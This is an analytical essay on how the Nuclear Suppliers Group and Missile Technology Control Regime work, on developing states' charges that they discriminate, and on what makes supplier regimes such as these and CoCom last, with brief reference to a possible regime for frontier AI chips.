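# How discriminatory supplier regimes last: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the case of frontier AI

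## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime work

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are informal groups of exporting states. NSG members coordinate what they sell for nuclear reactors, fuel plants and related industries, and MTCR members do the same for rockets, cruise missiles and large drones. Each member promises to withhold certain goods and know-how, or to sell them only on conditions that all members share, but neither group forbids any country to build anything. Such an arrangement is a supplier regime, and the constrained states are those that it denies technology or supplies on terms they had no part in setting.

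Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, point out that India and Mexico were at first sceptical of the regimes because they worried that they were blocking transfers of advanced technology, but later sought and won membership of one or more of them. This history is relevant again because the handful of countries that make the most advanced chips might try to set up a similar regime for artificial intelligence.

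### The treaty underneath

The nuclear regime is built on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in March 1970 and divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, called safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty.

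Under Article III.2 of the NPT, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), no party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared", so a licensing office can't tell from the text which pumps, for example, are covered. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen actual or potential suppliers met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and wrote a list. The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members. Its conditions for a buyer outside the treaty are modest. The buyer must accept safeguards on the item it buys and on the nuclear material that passes through it, and must promise not to turn that material into explosives. These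 conditions don't apply to the buyer's other nuclear plants.

Article III.2 has a second gap. Argentine ambassador Francisco Tropepi told the NPT's review conference on behalf of the NSG's chair that the article does not cover technology, such as a reactor design, or dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). A state could therefore comply with it fully and still sell much of what a weapons programme needs.

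### Two foundings

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. In response, seven suppliers met in London the following year: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. In their own history of the group, updated this year and included in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the members attribute the meetings to the explosion and to the lesson that a buyer could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The history does not name India, with which the members now trade under a special exemption. More governments joined, and after several years of bargaining the group published its guidelines in 1978.

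By its members' account, the NSG was then inactive from 1978 to 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. Two events revived it. In 1990 a committee of the NPT's review conference recommended tougher conditions of supply. Soon afterwards it emerged that Iraq, an NPT party, had been buying dual-use goods outside the guidelines to build equipment that the guidelines covered. In Warsaw in 1992, the members adopted a dual-use list, a system for telling one another about refused sales, and a requirement that buyers accept inspection of their whole nuclear programme. Ian Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete in the 1970s and became a working regime only in the 1990s. The dates support this, since most of the rules and procedures that a licensing officer would recognise today are from 1992 or later. Citing the NSG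 as fifty years of continuous restraint therefore overstates its age considerably.

The missile regime started later than the NSG, with a narrower group of countries. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) set it up in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. According to the MTCR's FAQ, the partners widened the aim in 1992 to include missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Missiles have no counterpart to the NPT. The nearest thing is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary code on ballistic missiles that grew out of talks among the regime's members and now has, by the MTCR's count, 130 subscribing states. So an MTCR member that refuses a sale mostly cannot appeal to a promise that the buyer or the seller made in a treaty, as an NSG member usually can.

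### A nuclear sale, step by step

Suppose a company in an NSG country wants to sell primary coolant pumps, which drive water through a reactor's core, to a foreign power utility. The pumps are on the NSG's Trigger List, which covers material and equipment made specially for nuclear work. The list is so named because exporting a listed item triggers a demand for safeguards in the country that receives it. The company applies to its own government for a licence, and the officials there consult the first part of the NSG's guidelines.

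Those guidelines require the buyer's government to give formal assurances, including that nobody will use the goods for a nuclear explosive, that it will protect the material physically, and that any later recipient will give the same assurances. If the buyer is a non-nuclear-weapon state, it must also have full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, whether imported or produced at home. Even when the buyer meets these conditions, the licensing government must satisfy itself that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The members added that last test in 1994 because, in rare cases, a buyer's signature on the NPT is not enough reassurance.

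The NSG's most important condition of supply is full-scope safeguards, which require a buyer to open its entire nuclear programme to inspectors. Under the Zangger rules a country could buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one beside it. Since 1992 NSG members have been supposed to refuse to sell that country the reactor. The condition binds only states that buy from members, but it applies even to a single shipment of pumps, and a state that keeps nuclear weapons outside the NPT cannot meet it. This shut out India, Pakistan and Israel, though the members made an exception for India in 2008. The wider membership of the NPT endorsed the condition in 1995, three years after the suppliers adopted it.

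The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are stricter for enrichment and reprocessing technology than for goods such as pumps. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Either process can produce material for the explosive core of a bomb, so the guidelines call for particular care when members export the plants, equipment or designs. The buyer must also promise not to transfer these items to a third country without the original supplier's consent.

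Suppose the company instead wants to export a turboexpander, which chills gas by letting it expand through a turbine. Many factories have legitimate uses for one, but it can also help to produce heavy water, which certain reactors need. The NSG therefore puts it on the second list, for dual-use items. Members are still adjusting the entry. Slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) showed in New York in May record a change to the temperature range in 2025 and the addition of helium. For dual-use goods, officials mostly ask about the end user, and whether the item could end up in a weapons programme or in a nuclear plant that no inspector visits.

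When a member government refuses an export licence, it notifies the other members, because the buyer will probably try a firm in another country. A second member government is not supposed to approve the sale until it has consulted the first. Members also expect one another not to make the refused sale, since a government that refuses a sale and then loses it to a foreign competitor has hurt its own industry without stopping the export. However, the written commitment requires the second government only to consult the first, so it may still approve the sale.

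A buyer may ask for an item that falls slightly below the list's technical thresholds, or for one that is not yet on any list. To address this, the members agreed in 2004 on "catch-all" controls, which give each government a legal basis to stop an unlisted item that is, or may be, meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

If the members' own history is right, suppliers rarely refuse NPT parties. It describes cooperation as the principle and restriction as the exception, and reports that nearly all refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Outsiders have no good way of checking this because the suppliers keep their exchanges confidential. The history also counts only formal refusals, so it leaves out buyers who never applied because they knew they would be refused.

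### A missile sale, step by step

The missile regime has one list, the Annex, in two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, together with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. It includes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, large drones and satellite launchers, but not manned aircraft, although bombers can also deliver nuclear weapons.

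Suppose a foreign space agency wants to buy a rocket stage to launch a satellite. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, the exporting government starts from a "strong presumption to deny", whatever the purpose. The peaceful purpose doesn't help much because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with modifications, carry a warhead to another continent. The government may approve the sale on rare occasions, but only if it gets binding undertakings from the buyer's government and itself takes responsibility for ensuring that the stage is used as stated. It may never export the factory that makes the stages, which is the only absolute ban in the regime.

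The same guidelines state that they are not meant to impede national space programmes, so long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. This offers little reassurance to a country that wants to build its own launcher, because any useful launcher could contribute to a missile programme.

Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, many of them dual-use, and also complete systems that reach 300 km with a smaller payload. If the company wants to sell accelerometers, which sense changes in motion and are used in both aircraft and missile guidance, the government decides case by case. It considers the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the parts would add to them, how credible the buyer's assurances are, and the risk that terrorists obtain the parts. If it concludes that the accelerometers are meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction,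 the strong presumption of denial applies here too.

A government that refuses an export then notifies the other partners, as in the nuclear case. Under their "no-undercut" policy, no partner considers selling the refused item before consulting the government that refused it. The policy depends on governments sending these notices, because a partner that hasn't heard about a refusal won't know to consult. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a 2002 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that 65 percent of members were failing to report their refusals on time. The association adds that slow or missing reports have continued.

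Formally, membership in either regime brings no privileges. The MTCR's guidelines do not distinguish between exports to partners and exports to anyone else, and the partners have said that joining does not entitle a country to technology. Most NSG members lack a complete fuel cycle, import much of what they need, and must give the same assurances as non-members, although they had a say in writing the rules.

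### Who decides and who enforces

Neither regime is a treaty, and no court could hold a member to its rules. Neither has a secretariat, so member governments do the administrative work. For the NSG, Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records and circulates papers, the United States runs the information system, and Germany hosts the public website. For the Missile Technology Control Regime, the French foreign ministry distributes the documents.

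Both groups decide by consensus, so every member has to accept any change to the lists or guidelines, the admission of a new member and the choice of the next chair. Neither group votes on individual sales, because each government licenses its own exports. The MTCR's guidelines call the decision to export "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government" that makes it, and the NSG's members say much the same about their own export decisions. A government therefore cannot repeal a rule alone, but it can interpret the rule loosely when its own exporters apply for licences. The United States did so with the MTCR's rules for some drones in 2020, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the change drew criticism for weakening the regime.

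Enforcement rests on national law. A company that ships listed goods without a licence breaks its own country's export law, and that country's customs officers and prosecutors handle the case. The European Union writes both regimes' lists into a regulation that applies in every member state, including those not admitted to the MTCR. The MTCR has no provisions for checking compliance, so partners who have doubts about one another discuss them bilaterally. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, but it does not require states to adopt the NSG's or the MTCR's list.

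Besides licensing its own exporters, the United States has a law to punish foreigners who trade in items that the missile regime restricts, and it has used such sanctions against China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017). China is not a member of the MTCR, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the rules. The regime is an informal understanding that binds nobody in international law, but because of these sanctions a company in a non-member state can still lose its business with the world's largest economy. The threat of sanctions lasts only as long as the US government chooses to maintain it.

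### Members and meetings in 2026

The NSG has 48 participating governments, including China and Russia. The MTCR has 35. Russia, Brazil and South Africa joined the MTCR in 1995, and India, its newest member, joined in 2016. China also applied, but SIPRI reports that the application stalled because members had doubts about Chinese exports, and that China's interest then faded. Countries outside the MTCR can become adherents, which apply its rules without being members. The MTCR lists four: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Three of these are EU states that would prefer to be members. In a July 2026 report, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, names nine EU countries whose accession has been blocked for years.

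Each regime is supposed to hold a plenary, its main decision-making meeting, every year. The NSG met in Cape Town in July 2025. According to the EEAS, members again could not agree on a public statement and deadlocked over who should chair the group next; Argentina is filling in until the end of 2026. The MTCR held no plenary in 2025 because of a dispute over its chairmanship. The latest one listed on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page, *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, was in Rio de Janeiro in October 2023, and the MTCR's news page has no plenary report more recent than Montreux, in October 2022. Technical work has continued. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, SIPRI's review of 2025, found that the export control regimes were still making small updates to their lists, and in April 2026 the IAEA published the NSG's revisions from the previous three years.

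## Why developing states call the regimes discriminatory

About three quarters of the United Nations' 193 member states are outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and more than four fifths are outside the Missile Technology Control Regime. Many of these states belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a caucus of mostly developing states that formed during the Cold War to stay out of both blocs. For decades the movement has complained in its declarations of "undue restrictions" on exports that developing countries want for peaceful purposes, and has called for controls that every state can help negotiate.

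Diplomats from developing states often call the existing controls "discriminatory", a word that covers three complaints. The first is that members keep for themselves what they deny to others. The second is that suppliers write rules for buyers who had no part in making them. The third is that suppliers make exceptions for their friends, whatever those friends have done. The complaints need separate answers because one could be true of a regime when the others are not. Suppliers who had all disarmed, for example, could still write their rules without consulting buyers.

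### Keeping what they deny to others

The best-known version of this complaint comes from India. In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an American journal article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He argues that the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers keep their arsenals because they believe deterrence works. If it works for them, he asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

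The nuclear powers' allies are protected too. Singh counts Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia among the places protected by nuclear weapons, whether their own or an ally's, leaving out only Africa and southern Asia. India fought a war with China in 1962, and China became a nuclear power two years later. By the 1990s, on Singh's account, China was helping Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. Singh calls these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", after South Africa's system of racial separation.

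The argument also explains why India tested when it did. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. Singh took this to mean that five arsenals had become permanently legitimate. India could build a weapon but had held off doing so openly in the hope that others would disarm, and it no longer saw any point in waiting.

In principle the inequality is temporary, because Article VI of the treaty commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the record makes this hard to take seriously. In the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a group of non-governmental organisations argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting the commitment. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired without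 a replacement. China is expanding its arsenal, and France has announced that it will too.

In May 2026 the NPT's parties met in New York for their review conference, held roughly every five years. An early draft of the final document included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Negotiators removed or weakened this passage, among others, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five nuclear powers quarrelled for much of the conference, but they worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the text, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

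The inequality is real, but some of the sharpest doubts about whether it justified India's tests came from South Asia. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian argued that India was safer in 1998 than a decade earlier, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved, and that Indian doctrine had always called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Singh's reasoning also applies to Pakistan, which tested its devices within three weeks, and to any other state with a nuclear-armed enemy and no protector. Anyone who accepts it must accept many more nuclear powers or hold out for the universal disarmament that Singh said India would prefer.

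Singh mainly criticises the treaty, but the supplier regimes extend the same inequality to trade. The NSG's full-scope condition exempts the recognised nuclear powers, so China can import a reactor while keeping its weapons plants closed to inspectors. India could not do the same until 2008. Similarly, an MTCR member that already has long-range missiles can keep them.

Suppliers reply that members get no preferential treatment when they buy from one another. This doesn't really answer the complaint, because the nuclear powers already have their weapons, and equal terms for importing pumps don't address a state's objection to those weapons.

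A better reply from suppliers is that denial often helps the neighbours of the state denied. A missile with a range of 300 km mainly threatens neighbouring countries. Singh himself provides evidence for this, because he spends much of his essay protesting that China kept passing missile technology and components to Pakistan after promising to stop, and that Washington was unable or unwilling to restrain it. If that is right, India suffered because a supplier sold too freely. India had a strong interest in other countries refusing to arm Pakistan, even though it resented being refused itself.

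India's record on chemical weapons suggests that its objection to unequal rules was sincere. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids every party to make, keep or use chemical weapons, so even the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks, had to destroy them. India joined at the start, declared its own stock and destroyed it under inspection. Singh cites India's membership of the chemical and biological weapons conventions as proof that it accepts disarmament when the rules are universal.

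This example may not show much about nuclear weapons. The great powers could accept an equal ban on chemical weapons partly because their armed forces no longer valued them much, whereas they value nuclear weapons a great deal. The equal ban also did not end the arguments about trade. Developing states have also objected to the Australia Group, a separate supplier regime that coordinates export controls on chemicals and biological agents. They argue that a country that has accepted the ban and its inspections should not face extra restrictions it never agreed to.

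### Rules that the buyers did not write

Exporting states wrote the nuclear and missile export rules. The best argument against this arrangement is that the NPT was a negotiated bargain, and a few exporters later added conditions to it on their own authority. A country that agreed in 1970 not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear energy had no say in the NSG's guidelines or its dual-use list.

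A United Nations record of a 2024 meeting to prepare for the NPT review conference includes a typical statement of the grievance. A delegate speaking for a group of states, in terms very close to the Non-Aligned Movement's, said that restricting nuclear exports for peaceful purposes to developing countries was "inconsistent with the Treaty". Two points later, the delegate reaffirmed the 1995 decision on supply arrangements, in which the NPT's parties endorsed the NSG's condition of full-scope safeguards.

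These positions are more consistent than they seem. The treaty's non-nuclear-weapon parties already accept full inspection, so the full-scope condition adds no obligation for them and restricts only the states that stayed outside. The parties dislike the rules that also apply to them, such as the dual-use list, the catch-all controls and the special caution about enrichment and reprocessing, none of which the NPT mentions. So the full-scope condition, the NSG's strictest general rule, is also the one that buyers can most plausibly be said to have consented to.

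Suppliers offer other states openness. The Zangger Committee, the older group that interprets the NPT's export clause, reminded the 2026 conference that the parties had called in 1995 for transparency in nuclear export controls, through dialogue among all interested parties. Transparency lets buyers read the rules and complain about them, but it does not give them a vote. Suppliers have a practical reason to withhold one. If every NPT party had needed to approve the dual-use list, Iraq could have vetoed the controls that its secret purchases had prompted.

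China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. In 2021 it proposed a resolution on peaceful uses of technology. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) reports that this was China's first initiative on arms control there in 30 years. The draft asserted that all countries have a right to exchange equipment, materials and technology for peaceful purposes, but its request to governments was milder. According to a United Nations summary a year later, the resolution urged them to take concrete measures to promote cooperation "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations".

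The meaning of the resolution depends largely on what counts as an obligation. If only treaties create obligations, an NSG member that refuses a sale no treaty forbids is restricting trade unduly. But a government that also counts its promises to other suppliers can comply with the resolution without changing anything. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so no exporter has to act on them.

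The UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Only about 40 percent of the UN's members voted for it, which is weak support for a text presented as the view of the developing world. The Non-Aligned Movement already had 113 members in 1998, so dozens of them must have abstained, voted against or stayed away.

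The dispute also did not divide states neatly into suppliers and buyers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 co-sponsors, including Pakistan, Cuba, Algeria and Syria. The list also included China and Russia, which both help to write the NSG rules that the Movement objects to. India, Brazil and South Africa, which had all joined at least one of the two regimes by then, were not on it.

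The UN General Assembly adopted further versions in December 2022 and December 2024, and China submitted a fourth this autumn. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), said that the new text urges governments to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their own international obligations. The Assembly adopted it on 4 December 2026, Beijing time, according to 万 and 曹's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026). Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that many states had voted for it, without giving a figure. He also mentioned artificial intelligence and a widening gap between North and South, and accused unnamed countries of using export controls to build a "technology iron curtain". China's complaint is now at least as much about advanced technology in general as about nuclear and missile technology.

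### Does Article IV give a right to technology?

Many of these statements rely on the legal claim that a state that complies with the NPT has a right to nuclear technology, and that a supplier that refuses to sell violates that right. This is true only if Article IV contains such a right, the buyer meets any conditions attached to it, and the right creates a duty for that particular supplier.

Some right to peaceful nuclear energy is hard to deny. Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". The wording implies that states already had this right and that the treaty leaves it alone. But a right to develop nuclear energy is different from a right to receive the technology from others. Governments also disagree about which activities the right covers.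 Iran and many non-aligned states include enrichment, because the article makes no exception for it. The United States has generally answered that the article doesn't mention enrichment, and that a general right to peaceful nuclear energy does not settle whether a state may have every technology involved.

Both sides accept that a party must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, which contain the treaty's promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. They disagree about who decides whether a party has done so. Critics of the suppliers would leave this to the IAEA's inspectors, and would hold a state only to what it has legally promised. At the 2024 meeting, the delegate quoted above warned the agency against turning voluntary confidence-building measures into legal duties. NSG members want to judge buyers themselves, on wider grounds. Their 1994 test lets a government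 refuse a buyer because of its own suspicions, even if the inspectors have never faulted that buyer, and the buyer has nowhere to appeal.

The claim is weakest on whether suppliers have a duty to sell. In the article's second paragraph, the parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. A government that tried to stop all nuclear trade with developing countries would surely be breaking this promise. But the paragraph specifies no seller, item, price or date, so it doesn't oblige any particular supplier to make a particular sale. If Germany refuses to license a set of coolant pumps, the utility that wanted them can't point to a German promise to supply them.

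Critics reasonably reply that one supplier's refusal does a buyer little harm, but that the buyer's right to buy is worth much less if all the suppliers agree to check with one another before selling to anyone one of them has refused. The NSG's system of refusal notices works roughly this way. Its members together control most of what the buyer needs, even though each can truthfully say that it owes that buyer nothing in particular.

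How serious this complaint is depends on how often suppliers refuse sales to NPT parties that comply with the treaty. By the NSG's own account this is very rare, but no outsider can check that account. Article IV can reasonably be read as forbidding a blanket embargo on compliant parties but permitting most individual refusals. That reading gives no clear legal answer for the cases in between, above all a coordinated refusal to sell enrichment technology.

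India, Pakistan and Israel cannot invoke Article IV, because it protects only parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Singh therefore had to argue from fairness and national security. Buyers of missile technology have no treaty to appeal to either.

### Exceptions for friends

The complaint about favouritism is the most damaging of the three because it is a charge that suppliers do not follow their own principles. Suppliers can at least defend a strict rule as a safety measure if it applies to all buyers. But if a supplier waives the rule for its allies, the buyers it still refuses will doubt that safety was ever the reason.

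According to Singh, nuclear powers passed weapons technology to "preferred clients" and paid no penalty for it. Singh's example is Pakistan. China supplied it, and the United States, which needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, kept denying that Pakistan had crossed the nuclear threshold. The timing supports this account, since Washington cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1990, the year after the Soviet army left Afghanistan. But China did not belong to the NSG at the time, so its sales are evidence of what suppliers did for their friends outside the regime and little evidence of favouritism within it.

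A better test of that is to compare how the NSG treated states in a similar position. India, Pakistan and Israel all acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, but only India received an exemption in 2008. Conduct explains part of the difference, since the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme had sold its technology to other countries. It doesn't explain why the members named one country instead of publishing criteria that any outsider could try to meet. Ten years after Singh's essay complained of discrimination, India had become the preferred client, and the states that reaffirm the 1995 supply condition are in effect objecting to India's exemption.

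### Iran and the 2026 Review Conference

The critics' newest example is Iran, although it concerns air strikes rather than exports. Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT, and the United States and Israel have attacked nuclear facilities there that were under IAEA safeguards. Hanson (2026) points out that the United States is a recognised nuclear power and that Israel never signed the treaty. Hanson thinks the campaign has undermined the treaty's foundations, including its promise of peaceful nuclear energy, and lists it among the developments that have deepened the sense of grievance in the Global South.

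The United States replies that Iran's treatment follows from its conduct. The IAEA's board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the US delegate told the conference that Iran had stockpiled uranium enriched to levels with no civilian purpose. This reply is serious, but it doesn't remove the unfairness that critics see, because Israel has never accepted full-scope safeguards and so cannot be in breach of them. Joining the treaty exposes a state to findings that it would avoid by staying out.

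This dispute was the main reason the conference failed. The United States insisted that the final document include a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and, according to Flatoff and Kimball, also objected that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning the attacks. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *One Day To Go* that an earlier version had also supported a diplomatic solution, but that this support was gone by the last days. On 22 May the president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

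The final draft still had a section on peaceful uses and some general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, but the parties adopted none of it. The United States then tried to save the paragraphs on how future conferences should work. These included sessions in which the nuclear powers would discuss their disarmament reports with the other parties, which many non-nuclear states had wanted for years. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked this as well. The Chinese delegate objected that nobody should pick one part out of a package.

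Flatoff and Kimball do not list export controls among the disputes they describe, so the old argument over suppliers' rules was probably not what divided the delegates. But this was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement, after 2015 and 2022, and the next is not due until 2031. Until then, the parties' 1995 decisions remain their main common text on nuclear supply. Those decisions endorse the suppliers' position on full-scope safeguards and call for suppliers to be open about their controls, but they give buyers no part in writing the lists.

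## What it means for a supplier regime to last

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was founded 51 years ago and the Missile Technology Control Regime 39 years ago. But the NSG went more than thirteen of those years without a plenary, so how long it has lasted depends on whether those years count.

A supplier regime is durable if it survives as a working body and its members still apply its rules. It has not lasted if governments follow old guidelines that nobody maintains, or if diplomats meet every year while their exporters ship whatever they like.

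A regime can last for decades without being very effective, meaning without doing much to prevent, delay or raise the cost of the programmes it targets. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, operated from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, concludes that it did not stop the Soviet Union from getting key technologies. CoCom may still have delayed Soviet access to them, but we can't judge its effectiveness from the fact that it lasted 45 years.

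A regime's legitimacy is the extent to which other states, above all the constrained ones, accept its members' right to make the rules. In 2011 the NSG had 46 members and was still growing. But in *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Hibbs (2011) reports from a workshop with officials from 30 of those governments that the group had to answer doubts about its credibility and complaints that it was an exclusive club.

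### Four signs of durability

An outsider can check whether a regime's members still meet, still apply its lists and can still change its rules, and whether other states still want to join.

Meetings are the easiest sign of a regime's survival to check, but a weak one. NTI's chronology of the MTCR records no plenary in 2010 or 2018. Yet in May 2018 the regime published a revised list that added controls on a rocket propellant, and its technical experts revised the list again that November.

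How members apply the lists matters most, but it is the hardest part to observe because it happens in national licensing offices. Perfect compliance would be too strict a standard. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to two reactors at Tarapur in India, which did not have full-scope safeguards, and justified this by an exception for supplies essential to safety. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017), virtually all the other members thought the shipment broke the guidelines, and in 2004 Russia suspended supply. A government that argues for an exception and eventually backs down still treats the rules as binding. It is harder to say this of 2006, when Russia invoked the same exception and met little opposition, since by then the United States also wanted to trade with India.

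Members also need to be able to change the rules, because a fixed list gradually goes out of date as technology advances. Since changes require consensus, a dispute between members can block them even while every government continues to license exports as before. Wolf and Weinstein point out that members also cannot expel Russia without Russia's agreement. Small technical amendments are weak evidence that a regime can still change. The MTCR's April 2024 update to its list, for example, altered only a technical note on iron alloys.

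Applications are a better measure of the desire to join than admissions, because a single member can keep an applicant out. Italy blocked India's application to the MTCR in October 2015. Eight months later the MTCR (2016) announced India's admission, the first in twelve years.

### Thirteen years without a plenary

The NSG agreed to publish its guidelines at its last full meeting of the 1970s, on 20 and 21 September 1977, and did not meet again until March 1991. In the meantime, twelve more states subscribed to the guidelines, from Australia in 1978 to Romania in 1990. A government could subscribe by writing to the IAEA. Members also kept applying the guidelines at home. For this reason Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, calls the group only "relatively inactive". Strulak, a Polish diplomat, took part in the meetings of the 1970s and chaired the 1992 meeting in Warsaw.

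Some of this activity involved both sides of the Cold War. Hibbs describes a West German exporter who used false declarations to pass Soviet heavy water on to Pakistan and India. Washington and Moscow both pursued the case. Moscow then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were shipping heavy water abroad in lots just under 1,000 kg, the amount at which the controls applied.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group lost the ability to change its rules. Its list stayed the same, while the older Zangger Committee kept meeting and added enrichment and reprocessing equipment to its own list. By 1990 the committee's list was considerably more detailed than the group's, even though suppliers had set up the group to go beyond the committee.

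Stewart shows from British files that the gap was worst for dual-use goods. As early as 1976, Britain suspected that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, devices that control the frequency of an electric current. Lifts use them, and certain high-frequency models suit enrichment centrifuges. The NSG had no rule for such goods and no meeting at which anyone could propose one. Britain therefore put inverters under its own export controls in 1978, but Pakistan had working centrifuges that same year. Britain also began lobbying eleven other governments, five whose firms it believed made inverters and six whose firms might.

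Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have become the main forum for controlling such purchases if it had kept meeting. That may be right, but the same files give some reason to doubt it. Britain was wary of raising Pakistan with the Soviet Union, a member, and France preferred informal approaches, so a plenary in 1978 might well have kept inverters off the agenda.

The NSG had stopped meeting mainly because France, then outside the NPT, would not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. The Carter administration turned to reprocessing and set up a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which in effect shelved the dispute. France also argued that another meeting would make non-members feel again that the suppliers were ganging up on them. The charge of discrimination helped to keep the group from meeting for more than a decade. Although durability and legitimacy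 are different, too little legitimacy can make a regime less durable.

Strulak instead blames commercial interest, since some suppliers didn't want to lose sales because of stricter conditions. The two explanations are compatible, because a principled objection to discrimination could also protect a country's exports. The Cold War is not the cause in either explanation, and the Soviet Union was among the members that wanted more meetings.

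As a working body, then, the NSG has lasted 35 years, although its guidelines are older.

### How Iraq revived the group

All 26 states that followed the guidelines attended the meeting in The Hague in March 1991. *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023), a British record of the meeting, describes it as a success despite early worries about its informality. According to Stewart, the informality was partly for Moscow's benefit, because a Soviet official had argued that the group should not reconvene without large customers such as India.

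Accounts of the revival usually attribute it to Iraq. Strulak writes that the Gulf War showed members how large the gap in their controls was. But Stewart quotes Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, as denying that members had suddenly discovered the problem because of Iraq. Thorne said the war gave the initiative the support it needed for early agreement.

The timing supports Thorne's account. The meeting opened within a week of the ceasefire, but IAEA inspectors did not start looking for Iraq's secret programme until May. Their discoveries can't have prompted the meeting in The Hague, although they probably did a lot to get the agreement finished. France also reversed its position and decided in 1991 to join the NPT, which meant that members could soon demand full-scope safeguards without disrupting trade among themselves.

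Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a dual-use list in Warsaw, along with refusal notices and the full-scope condition. The group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) puts the list at about 65 items and includes the safety exception that Russia later used at Tarapur. Existing contracts could also continue, though members expected governments to bring them into line as soon as possible.

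Two routine decisions by members, to meet at least once a year and to have a permanent point of contact, probably did the most to make the group last. In the 1970s it had met only when enough governments wanted to, and one reluctant member with a distracted ally had been enough to end the meetings.

### CoCom and its successor

CoCom poses the opposite problem, because its members abolished the organization but kept many of its rules. It had 17 members by the end. Their officials met weekly in an annex to the American embassy in Paris, and a government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the approval of all the others. After the Cold War, the American government came to think that the embargo was holding back economic reform in Russia, and the members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994.

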